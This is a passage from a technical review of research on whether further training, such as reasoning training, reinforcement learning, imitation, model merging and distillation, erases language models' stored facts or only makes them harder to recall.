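Other changes in behaviour can also look like missing knowledge. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) reports marked changes in robustness and default behaviour, as well as in stored knowledge, after further training of models with up to 80 billion parameters. After instruction fine-tuning on legal material, scores for how much the models' responses covered fell by 0.9 per cent for Qwen models, 14.1 per cent for Llama and 18.5 per cent for Gemma. A model that gives less complete responses will leave out some facts it could still have stated.

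### Blending the old weights back in

If training has damaged what a model knows, mixing in some of its earlier weights might repair the damage. This is *model merging*, and in its simplest form it is a weighted average:

merged weights = α × (weights before training) + (1 − α) × (weights after training)

The method needs no training data and almost no computation. Harmon and colleagues tried it on two reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with α at 0.2 and 0.8, and on a code model.

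With OpenThinker-7B, merging at 0.8 regained what the reasoning model had lost in the liberal arts and kept most of its improvement in mathematics. Reasoning training had lowered the adjusted score in the liberal arts from 73.0 to 59.2 per cent, and the merged model scored 73.3. In mathematics, the original model scored 65.3 per cent, the reasoning model 72.1 and the merged model 70.1.

With the same recipe, OpenThinker3-7B merged at 0.8 scored about 32 per cent on these tests, while the original model and the reasoning model both scored about 64. The merged model often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer. Mixing in even a small share of the earlier weights lowered the code model's scores.

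Harmon and colleagues conclude that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting. They suspect that training had moved the weights too far for averaging the two models' weights to work, and note that earlier successful merges often combined eight or more models instead of two. Thede and colleagues also found no remedy that worked for every model.

### Five states of a fact

Even when graded correctly, a wrong answer does not show whether the fact is still in the model's weights. To address this, Calderon and colleagues ask ten questions about each of the 2,150 Wikipedia facts in their test set, WikiProfile. Two are storage questions, which come with the passage leading up to the fact, four are ordinary questions, and four are multiple-choice versions of the ordinary ones. An automated pipeline built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, used web searches to discard ambiguous ones,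 and dropped a fact if any of its questions failed.

They tested 13 models with thinking switched on and off, or with and without a prompt to reason step by step if the model had no thinking mode. Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. For each question:

grade = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

The calculation leaves out answers that were only partly right or that the grader could not judge. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. A stored fact needs one passed storage question, always without thinking, and a known fact needs all four ordinary ones. Testing knowledge both with and without thinking gives five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each:

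| Profile | Stored | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
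| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Inference without encoding" covers facts that a model may have worked out from other facts, though the storage questions may also have failed to detect some that it had stored.

The strongest models stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking. When these models give a wrong answer about something in Wikipedia, the cause is much more likely to be a failure of recall than a missing fact. For small models, a missing fact is the more likely cause. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85 to 23 per cent, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent. Calderon and colleagues therefore argue that future gains in factual accuracy may depend less on larger models or more data than on better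 use of what models already store.

GPT-5 recalled about 65 per cent of the facts it stored when it had to pass all four questions about each fact. That share rose to 74 per cent when it had to pass only the two reversed questions, and to 82.9 per cent when it had to pass only the two in the same direction as the Wikipedia text. Counting only the questions in the original direction would therefore cut the gap between what GPT-5 stores and what it recalls by about half.

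The storage questions may also overcount stored facts, because the passages have a median length of 100 words and a capable model could sometimes infer the missing name from the details around it. Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that a reader could not guess from the passage. Their result also holds under a much stricter pass mark of 0.99, at which the strongest models still counted as storing nearly all the facts. Occasional lucky answers therefore can't explain the result, but the models could still be consistently inferring names from the passages.

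### Rare facts and reversed questions

Researchers have usually attributed poor scores on obscure facts to a lack of capacity, meaning the model never stored those facts firmly enough. To test this, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 per cent of the obscure facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of five points. Of the facts it stored, it directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the obscure ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points.

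The other leading models showed the same pattern, while the smaller Gemma models also had large gaps in storage. This matters for the dispute over reasoning training because a drop in scores on obscure facts, such as Olmo 3's on PopQA, could come from harder recall even though it looks like the loss of weakly stored knowledge. Strong models already have the most trouble recalling obscure facts, so a training stage that made recall slightly harder would lower those scores first.

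Reversing a question has a similar effect. GPT-5's recall was nine points lower for reversed questions than for the originals. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both kinds. The models could pick out the answer in either direction but had more trouble producing it in reverse. Earlier researchers had taken this weakness, known as the *reversal curse*, as a sign that models learn an association in one direction only. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

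The result for reversed questions shows that a model can pick out an answer that it cannot produce. Training could therefore make a fact much harder to recall without changing any of the multiple-choice results that Harmon and colleagues counted.

### What thinking brings back

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model stored but could not recall directly. For GPT-5, 33.7 per cent of facts were in this state, and thinking recovered 21.5 percentage points of that. Thinking produced answers for less than 20 per cent of the facts that a model had not stored, so it seems mainly to help models recall facts they already store. It also helped most where direct recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, and cutting GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from nine points to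 two.

When the models trained to think did so, they gave at least one right answer in eight to more questions, and they were also consistently right on more questions. If thinking had helped only by making the eight answers more varied, right answers should have become less consistent. The three larger Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and reasoned only because they were prompted to, also gave at least one right answer to more questions, but were consistently right on fewer.

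Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may need to be trained to use thinking to recall facts, which would be a benefit of reasoning training. They acknowledge that the Gemma models also differ from the others in size, data and later training.

There is also weak evidence from the OpenAI models that training to reason may reduce direct recall. GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode, stored about as many of the facts as GPT-5 (95.6 per cent and 95.3 per cent). But GPT-4.1 recalled 65.7 per cent of them directly, while GPT-5 with thinking switched off recalled 61.6 per cent and the newer GPT-5.2 recalled 56.6 per cent. Counting facts that each model knew either with or without thinking, GPT-5 knew 84.1 per cent and GPT-4.1 knew 76.7 per cent.

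A model that had learned to rely on thinking to recall facts would show this pattern. But the three OpenAI models are separate products, and there is no evidence that they share a base model or training text. Gemini 3 Pro, which is also trained to think, recalled more facts directly than any of them.

### A missing before and after

Calderon and colleagues profiled only finished models, so their results show that recall failures are common but can't show whether reasoning training causes them. Harmon and colleagues compared models before and after training, but their tests mostly measure whether a model can recognise an answer or work it out.

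Profiling an open model at each stage of its training would combine the two approaches. If a fact moved from direct recall to recall with thinking, the model would still have it but would need more computation to reach it. If the fact moved to recall failure, that would indicate loss of access. If it moved to encoding failure, that would be evidence of erasure but not proof, because a model trained to answer questions may become worse at completing a passage for other reasons. Calderon and colleagues reduce this problem by including a storage question that puts a direct question after the passage. They estimate that profiling a frontier model costs about 500 dollars.

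Such a study would need to account for chance. With eight answers per question, the percentage of questions that a model passes is stable to within about half a percentage point, but a single fact with a grade near 0.5 can easily move from one profile to another. Profiling the unchanged model twice would show how many facts move by chance alone.

The choice of facts also limits the result. Every fact in WikiProfile comes from the opening summary of a Wikipedia article, and developers commonly include Wikipedia in their pretraining text, so even the least-visited pages are far from the rarest material a model sees. A fact that appeared once in a local newspaper may never have entered the weights, or may be stored so weakly that a small change removes it. The high storage rates for Wikipedia facts are weak evidence about such rare facts, which a model should lose first if the erosion view is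 right.

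## Whether reinforcement learning preserves more than imitation

A developer can improve a model's mathematical reasoning by training it to imitate worked solutions or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct attempts. Both methods can reach similar scores in mathematics, but several groups have found that a model keeps more of its existing abilities with reinforcement learning. The leading explanation is that a model trained on its own answers changes only about as much as the new task requires. If so, reinforcement learning should also preserve stored facts better, although few of the comparisons test recall directly.

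### New tasks and old abilities

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning, they gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For imitation, they used mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry solutions written by GPT-4o, and kept only those that reached the right answer.

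The outcome depends on settings such as the learning rate, so researchers trained dozens of versions with each method and compared the best combinations of new and old performance. They measured old abilities on six general benchmarks. Those scores hardly changed when models learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but fell when they learned it by imitation. They fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off when they learned chemistry by imitation.

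### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

To find out what determines the loss, Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs than were practical with language models, so they used a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. In the digit task, any even digit counted as correct for a picture of an even digit, and any odd digit for a picture of an odd one. They then trained the network further on digits alone, using several methods and many settings, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

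On the digit task, a curve fitted to the KL divergence between the starting network and the trained one accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved reached an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58, which agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that the size of the weight change does not explain a model's errors. In the language models, the R² for divergence was 0.71, a weaker fit that the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

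A simple case shows how two equally accurate models can differ in divergence. Suppose the starting model sees an even digit and gives "2" a probability of 0.4, "4" a probability of 0.1 and the odd digits 0.5 between them. It could become perfectly accurate by dropping the odd digits and rescaling the rest to 0.8 and 0.2, or by always answering "4":

rescaled answers: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69

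always "4": 1 × ln(1/0.1) = 2.30

Both models earn full reward, but the second has moved much further from its starting point. No perfectly accurate model can score below 0.69, because for any such model:

divergence = −ln(probability the old model gave to right answers) + divergence from the rescaled answers

The first term is −ln(0.5), or 0.69, whatever the new model does. The second is zero only if the new model keeps the old model's proportions among the right answers.

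These figures give the divergence of the new model from the old, which weights each term by the new model's probabilities. The law that Shenfeld and colleagues propose uses the divergence of the old model from the new. Both results would then be infinite, because the old model gives odd digits some probability and both new models give them none. A real network never gives a digit exactly zero probability. If the rescaled model left 1 per cent on odd digits, and the other model left 1 per cent on odd digits and 1 per cent on "2", the figures would be 1.61 and 3.20, so the order stays the same. In the digit experiment, the divergence of the new model from the old predicted forgetting almost as well as the one used in the law, with an R² of 0.93.

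Reinforcement learning tends towards the rescaled answers because it learns from the model's own samples, in which four-fifths of the right answers are "2" and one-fifth are "4". Imitation moves the model towards the labels, so if every label is "4", the model ends up always answering "4".

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning of this kind converges to the nearest perfectly accurate model. Their proof assumes that each step fits the reweighted answers almost exactly, and requires a mathematical property that they acknowledge neural networks generally lack. In practice, small updates push each right answer in proportion to its current probability, so "2" gets four times the push of "4" and its share would drift above 80 per cent. Even a model that always answered "2" would have a divergence of only 0.92.

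### Imitation with ideal labels

If divergence causes the forgetting, SFT should do as well as reinforcement learning when its labels stay close to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the digit task, where they could calculate the rescaled distribution for every image and draw labels from it. SFT on these ideal labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy. SFT on labels from a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

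They also tried two arbitrary sets of correct labels, one with "0" for every even digit and "1" for every odd digit. The two sets produced different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the same relation between divergence and forgetting.

This is the best evidence for the law, because the researchers changed the divergence while keeping the training method the same. But they ran the ideal-label test only on digits, and nobody can calculate the ideal distribution over all correct proofs of a theorem. The researchers also say they cannot yet explain why a large divergence on a new task should damage old abilities.

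### The model's own answers

Reinforcement learning may preserve old abilities because the model learns from its own current answers or because wrong answers are penalised. To separate these explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods on the chemistry task. One rewarded the model's own right answers and ignored its wrong ones. The other learned from right and wrong answers written by other models. The two methods that used the model's own answers preserved old abilities better and diverged less from the original model, whether or not they penalised mistakes.

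Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to follow instructions, to answer questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects) or to solve Countdown, a game that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. In SFT, the models imitated correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the gain on the new task, then the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points:

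| Model | New task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
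| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE, an older form of reinforcement learning, does not grade answers against one another as GRPO does. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot almost as little, so grading answers against one another cannot be what protects old abilities. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

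Chen and colleagues then had models imitate their own correct answers, collected once before training. After learning MMLU this way, Llama-3.2-1B lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 after reinforcement learning, and its divergence was 39.3, compared with 4.1. The law might seem to predict less forgetting, since in the digit example such answers would follow the rescaled distribution. The loss was probably larger because a fixed collection contains only a few of the answers the model could give, and going over it twice teaches the model those particular texts.

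Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting, and it costs a developer far less than sampling answers before every update. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that fresh samples accounted for most of the improvement in factual recall.

### Why a narrow search can protect old abilities

The advantage of reinforcement learning is surprising from one theoretical view. Reinforcement learning might be expected to make a model lose old abilities more readily, because it lets the model concentrate its probability on a few good answers, while SFT encourages a wider spread.

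Chen and colleagues examined this using one bell curve to represent old knowledge and another to represent the new task. A model had to cover both. A model with a single curve could reach the new task only by moving away from the old curve. By the time it covered 90 per cent more of the new task's curve, its overlap with the old curve had fallen by 64 percentage points under the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) objective and by 70 under the reinforcement learning objective.

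A model with two curves behaved differently. Training with the reinforcement learning objective moved the spare curve to the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while training with the SFT objective reduced the model's overlap with the old knowledge by 12 points. Chen and colleagues consider the two-curve model the closer analogy because language models can already do many different things.

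The reinforcement learning objective also caused forgetting when the new task was further from what the starting model already did. Its protection against forgetting may therefore depend on the starting model already producing something close to the desired behaviour.

Their measurements also weaken the proposed law. Divergence and forgetting correlated at only 0.52 across all their models, methods and tasks. When Qwen2.5-1.5B learned MMLU by imitating its own answers, it lost 14.0 points with a divergence of 3.0, while imitating the larger model's answers led to a loss of 11.9 points with a divergence of 9.2. Pooling different tasks probably lowered the correlation, since divergences ranged from 35 to more than 1,200 on Countdown but stayed below 50 on MMLU. In these results, divergence still separates reinforcement learning from imitation, but it poorly predicts which form of imitation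 causes more forgetting.

### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines more typical reasoning training than an instruction-following test or an arithmetic game. It compares more than 20 openly available reasoning models with the models they were trained from. On tests that require little reasoning, all nine imitation-trained models in the main table got worse, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning improved. The sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, got slightly worse.

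Those models also differ in size and data, so the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One imitation version learned from Qwen3-32B's solutions with thinking switched on, and another learned from its solutions with thinking off. The reinforcement learning version received only a reward for correct answers. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

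| Test | Base | Imitation, with thinking | Imitation, without thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exam questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a supplied passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

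HeadQA comes closest to testing stored facts. Imitation lowered the HeadQA score by less than three points, and reinforcement learning raised it by about as much. The losses on the other tests were much larger, but they are hard to interpret as lost knowledge. In HaluEval, models judge whether content is made up, so guessing should be right about half the time. A score of 2 or 3 per cent must therefore mean that the models rarely gave an answer the grader could use. In CoQA, models are given the passage that contains the answer, so they don't need to recall it.

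CoQA also accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the reinforcement learning model's improvement on tests that need little reasoning, as calculated in the summary measure of transfer. Huan and colleagues average each test's percentage gain over the base score, so CoQA's rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a gain of 182 per cent.

The divergences fit the explanation in *RL's Razor*. On mathematics problems, the imitation model trained without thinking had a divergence of 0.372 from the base model, and the reinforcement learning model had 0.084. On instructions, the figures were 0.283 and 0.019. When asked to write a resignation email, the reinforcement learning model wrote 14 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. An imitation model wrote 158, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that suit a long solution. The counts exaggerate the contrast because longer text gives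 more opportunities for such differences, but the example shows habits from mathematics spreading to a request where they were useless.

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, divided the abilities of these same 14-billion-parameter models into five skills, including one they call fact retrieval. On mathematics, the imitation model was worse than the base model at fact retrieval, while reinforcement learning left the skills more evenly developed. Fact retrieval here means recalling the theorem or formula that a problem requires, which differs from remembering who won an award. Because the study reused the released models, its result also does not independently confirm the comparison.

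### Circuits and features

Other researchers have looked inside the models for a better explanation than divergence. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as it learned to answer science questions. They searched for its *circuit*, the set of attention heads that produces its answers. Attention heads are components that carry information between tokens.

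The original circuit contained 297 heads, about half of those in the model. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52 per cent of the original ones, only slightly more than the 46 per cent expected if the same number of heads were picked at random. After reinforcement learning, it had about 296 heads and included 68 per cent of the original ones, compared with 51 per cent expected by chance.

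The reinforcement learning model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model, even though its outputs diverged further from the starting model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that divergence alone may not predict forgetting. Their result does not directly contradict the law, because they measured divergence on the old tasks and the law concerns divergence on the new task.

They also began reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so they did not compare reinforcement learning and SFT from the same starting point. They found that reinforcement learning after SFT can restore part of the original circuit. It is unclear whether this helps factual recall, because they searched only attention heads, and models seem to store facts largely in their MLP layers.

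In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data, using either imitation or reinforcement learning. They then used an auxiliary network to describe each trained model and its starting model with a shared set of *features*, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. The models trained by imitation quickly gained many new features and lost many of their original ones, while those trained by reinforcement learning gained and lost few.

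The larger model's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6 to 30.1 per cent after imitation but only to 76.1 after reinforcement learning. The smaller model began at 20.1 per cent, about what guessing among five options would give, and rose to 50.5 after reinforcement learning. Training on mathematics problems is very unlikely to have taught it everyday knowledge, so before training it was probably failing to use knowledge it already stored.

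Shi and colleagues tested that idea by finding features that were more active in the reinforcement learning model on questions it had begun to answer correctly, and strengthening those features in the starting models. This corrected the answers to 21 to 38 per cent of the questions in the smaller model, depending on the test, and 13 to 56 per cent in the larger one. Choosing a new option at random would correct roughly 20 to 25 per cent, so only the higher figures are good evidence that the features brought out stored knowledge.

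### When imitation has longer to work

The comparison may also depend on when researchers stop training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate about 20,000 correct mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, much as Huan and colleagues had found. When they continued for eight passes, many of the scores that had fallen recovered and ended above the base model's. The IFEval score, for example, finished at 68.9 per cent, compared with 64.2 before training.

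The mathematics solutions could not have retaught the model to follow varied instructions, so the model must have kept most of the ability that it seemed to lose during the dip. This resembles the recovery of the red facts in Palit and colleagues' experiment. The model's responses also grew much longer early in training and later shortened, so part of the dip probably came from long, unproductive reasoning rather than lost ability.

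Scores did not always recover. Qwen3-1.7B improved little or got worse on every test. When the 14-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate human-written solutions of uneven quality, its IFEval score ended at 52.8 per cent. A high learning rate held constant for 16 passes through the training data caused broad losses, including in mathematics.

Ren and colleagues also compared imitation with GRPO, using the same starting model, problems and number of updates. Imitation scored higher on all five reasoning tests, but the results on general abilities were mixed. The researchers do not claim that imitation is better overall, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to its reward.

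The choice of starting model could explain part of the disagreement with earlier work. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. started with instruct models, which already answered in a suitable form and could become worse at doing so. Ren et al. started with base models, which had more room to improve in how they answered. That improvement could offset a loss of knowledge in the final score and so hide it.

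Released models don't consistently show an advantage for reinforcement learning. In Harmon and colleagues' question-by-question counts, reasoning models built from the same base lost similar shares of answers however they were trained, and in Yao and colleagues' comparison, some models trained by reinforcement learning alone lost heavily. These results need not contradict the law, because nobody measured the divergences, and a long run of reinforcement learning could move a model far from its starting point. Huan and colleagues trained for only 140 steps, and Olmo 3's PopQA score fell during a longer run, so the small losses in short experiments may not carry over to full-scale training.

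### What general benchmarks measure

Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning preserves more than imitation comes from tests that require few stored facts. Shenfeld and colleagues' six benchmarks include choosing a plausible ending to a passage, working out what a pronoun refers to, following instructions and writing code. Chen and colleagues include two tests of safety behaviour in the average drops they report.

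MMLU requires knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. But its multiple-choice format can hide a loss of recall, and Chen and colleagues also prompted the model to reason before choosing an answer.

Scores on such tests can also change a lot without any change in stored facts. Ren and colleagues trained models to imitate long solutions to Countdown, a number game whose solutions contain arithmetic and almost nothing about the world. This raised scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 61.8 to 65.4 per cent in Qwen3-14B and from 34.3 to 47.5 per cent in InternLM2.5-20B. Since this training added 13 points to one model's score, a different change in how a model answers could plausibly remove as many.

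In an extreme case from Chen and colleagues' results, a judge compared Llama-3.1-8B's conversational replies with GPT-4's. The judge preferred Llama's replies in 41.6 per cent of comparisons before training and in none after the model had imitated solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game. The model had probably begun to treat every request as a number puzzle, since the training is very unlikely to have erased everything it needed for conversation.

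Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark scores can reflect mismatches in answer format as well as real losses, so they also compared how their models represented random paragraphs from Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and imitation 0.56, where 1 means that the representations of the paragraphs relate to one another just as they did in the starting model. This comparison does not depend on answer format, and it uses text full of facts. But the paragraphs supply those facts, so it does not test whether a model can recall them, and a changed representation does not prove that the model has lost a fact.

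Few studies report closed-book results after training on mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found that imitating mathematics solutions sharply lowered Ministral-8B's TriviaQA score but did not lower Qwen2.5-7B's. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics left Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA and PopQA scores almost unchanged. These results are consistent with reinforcement learning preserving more knowledge than imitation, but the difference could also come from the models, since a Qwen model kept its recall under imitation too.

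A fair test would use a model that is known to lose recall, such as Ministral-8B. Researchers would train one copy by imitation and another by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems until their scores were equal, then count the closed-book answers each had lost. A third copy could imitate its own correct solutions, newly sampled on every pass. If on-policy data protects stored facts as well as general abilities, the third copy should lose little more than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

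## What distillation does to factual recall

Most of the imitation in those comparisons was distillation from another model's written solutions. A student can also learn from the probabilities a teacher assigns to every possible next token. These convey the teacher's uncertainty, which is lost when the student sees only the tokens the teacher chose. This matters for facts because teachers are less certain about them than about mathematics.

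### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, tested this form of distillation during pretraining and *mid-training*, the stage between pretraining and instruction training. In mid-training, the model still trains by predicting text, but from a smaller collection that developers choose to strengthen abilities such as mathematics.

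Distillation adds to the ordinary next-token penalty a second penalty for differing from the teacher:

loss = (1 − α) × (next-token penalty) + α × (KL divergence between teacher and student)

The student learns only from the text when α is 0 and only from the teacher when α is 1. The standard *forward* divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability, and the *reverse* divergence weights it by the student's.

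The students were OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters, and the teachers were OLMo-2 instruct models with 1, 7 and 13 billion. Some students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. Others started from a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained on 60 billion more. Both groups used the same mixture of text, so the text cannot be why distillation affected them differently. Besides their starting points, the groups differed in learning rate and amount of training.

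In pretraining, a moderate amount of forward distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training it still improved reasoning, but neither forward nor reverse distillation matched ordinary training on recall at any value of α. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher and α at 0.5, average recall on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA was 29.0 per cent with forward distillation and 28.5 with reverse, compared with 30.3 without a teacher.

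The student had scored 27.2 per cent before mid-training, so its recall improved under all three methods. The gap reflects slower improvement under distillation, not an overall loss of recall. The student may still have forgotten some individual facts, because the average score would not show those losses.

### Why the teacher helps less with facts

He and colleagues measured a teacher's uncertainty at each position by the *entropy* of its prediction, which is zero when the teacher gives one token all the probability and grows as it spreads the probability over more tokens. Entropy was lower on mathematics and instruction data than on web pages, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. When one token from each group was compared, the teacher was more certain about the mathematics or instruction token 74 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the teacher. Teachers from other model families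 showed the same difference. Base models did too, so instruction training did not create it.

The student had also already learned most of the facts the teacher was certain about. The researchers sorted test questions into fifths by the teacher's entropy at the start of the answer, then checked whether a student trained without a teacher ranked a correct first token highest. By the end of pretraining, it did so for 67 per cent of the questions in the lowest-entropy fifth and 5 per cent of those in the highest. Facts that are rare in the training text are probably hard for both models. The facts the student still had to learn in mid-training were therefore mostly those the teacher could help with least.

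The loss formula shows what happens to those facts. Let s be the probability the student gives the right answer, and t the probability the teacher gives it. Ordinary training raises the answer's score with a strength of 1 − s. With forward distillation the strength is:

(1 − α) × (1 − s) + α × (t − s)

If s is 0.05 and α is 0.5, the strength without a teacher is 0.95. If the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, distillation leaves the strength almost unchanged at 0.925. If the teacher also gives it 0.05, the second term is zero and the strength halves to 0.475. When the student is more confident than the teacher, the second term is negative and pulls the student's probability back toward the teacher's.

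This version leaves out the *temperature*, a setting that flattened both models' probabilities and doubled the weight of the second term in the experiments. When temperature is included, a confident teacher can influence the student more than the text does. This helps explain the gains in pretraining, when the student had not yet learned the easy facts.

For the highest-entropy facts, the measured signal fell to about half its ordinary strength. The size of the drop depends on the choice of α, because when the teacher contributes almost nothing, only the 1 − α share from the text is left. An α of 0.7 would leave about 30 per cent.

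A teacher model can recall far more facts than its student and still give weak guidance on the facts the student has yet to learn. The 7-billion-parameter teacher answered 75.8 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly, while the student began mid-training at 52.5 per cent.

### Switching between the teacher and the text

The remedy is to use the teacher only where it is confident. In *switch distillation*, the fifth of tokens with the lowest teacher entropy train the student to match the teacher, and the rest train it on the text alone. Leaving out a constant factor:

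loss = (average reverse divergence over the confident fifth) + (average next-token penalty over the rest)

After mid-training, He and colleagues put every student through the same later stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and two rounds of RLVR. These are average scores, in per cent, with the 7-billion-parameter teacher:

| Mid-training method | Reasoning after mid-training | Recall after mid-training | Reasoning after later stages | Recall after later stages |
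|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| Forward distillation | 36.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| Reverse distillation | 38.8 | 28.5 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| Switch distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |

Switching gave the largest gain in reasoning and recovered some of the missing recall. Because the formula averages the two groups of tokens separately, each confident token counts about four times as much as a token in the other group. Weighting all tokens equally raised recall by about a point, roughly to the text-only student's level. It lowered reasoning by 5.4 points, but reasoning was still far above the text-only student's.

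Recall depends heavily on the rule for choosing which tokens use the teacher. One variant used the teacher wherever its top prediction matched the text, up to the same limit of a fifth of all tokens. Average recall fell to 24.2 per cent, three points below where the student had started, although this rule sounds at least as sensible as the one that worked.

The later stages erased the text-only student's advantage. It lost 2.8 points of recall, while the switch-distilled student lost 1.1 and ended slightly ahead. That lead was not statistically significant on any of the three tests, so it is safer to conclude only that the gap closed. Most of the text-only student's loss, about 1.6 points, came during supervised fine-tuning, even though the researchers had lowered the learning rate to limit forgetting. The text-only, forward and switch-distilled students each lost between 0.6 and 0.9 points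 over the two rounds of RLVR combined. The extra facts the text-only student had learned may have been its newest and least secure, which would fit the view that models forget weakly held facts first, but nobody checked which answers it lost.

Multiple-choice tests would have been a misleading measure of factual recall. During mid-training, forward distillation raised the MMLU score to 49.5 per cent, compared with 43.6 per cent for text-only training, while it slowed recall. Later, the first round of RLVR cut the text-only student's MMLU score from 41.1 to 31.1 per cent, while its TriviaQA score changed by less than a point.

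The main experiments used a single small student. A check with SmolLM2, an even smaller model from another family, showed the same pattern with more noise.

### New knowledge or only new habits

A student that copies written reasoning trains on the teacher's text like any other text, without matching the teacher's probabilities. A fact in that text therefore gets the full training signal, however unsure the teacher was. This makes written answers a better way to pass on facts, but it also exposes the student to the interference with similar old facts that Kaplan and colleagues measured. The effect on recall therefore depends heavily on how much new knowledge the text contains.

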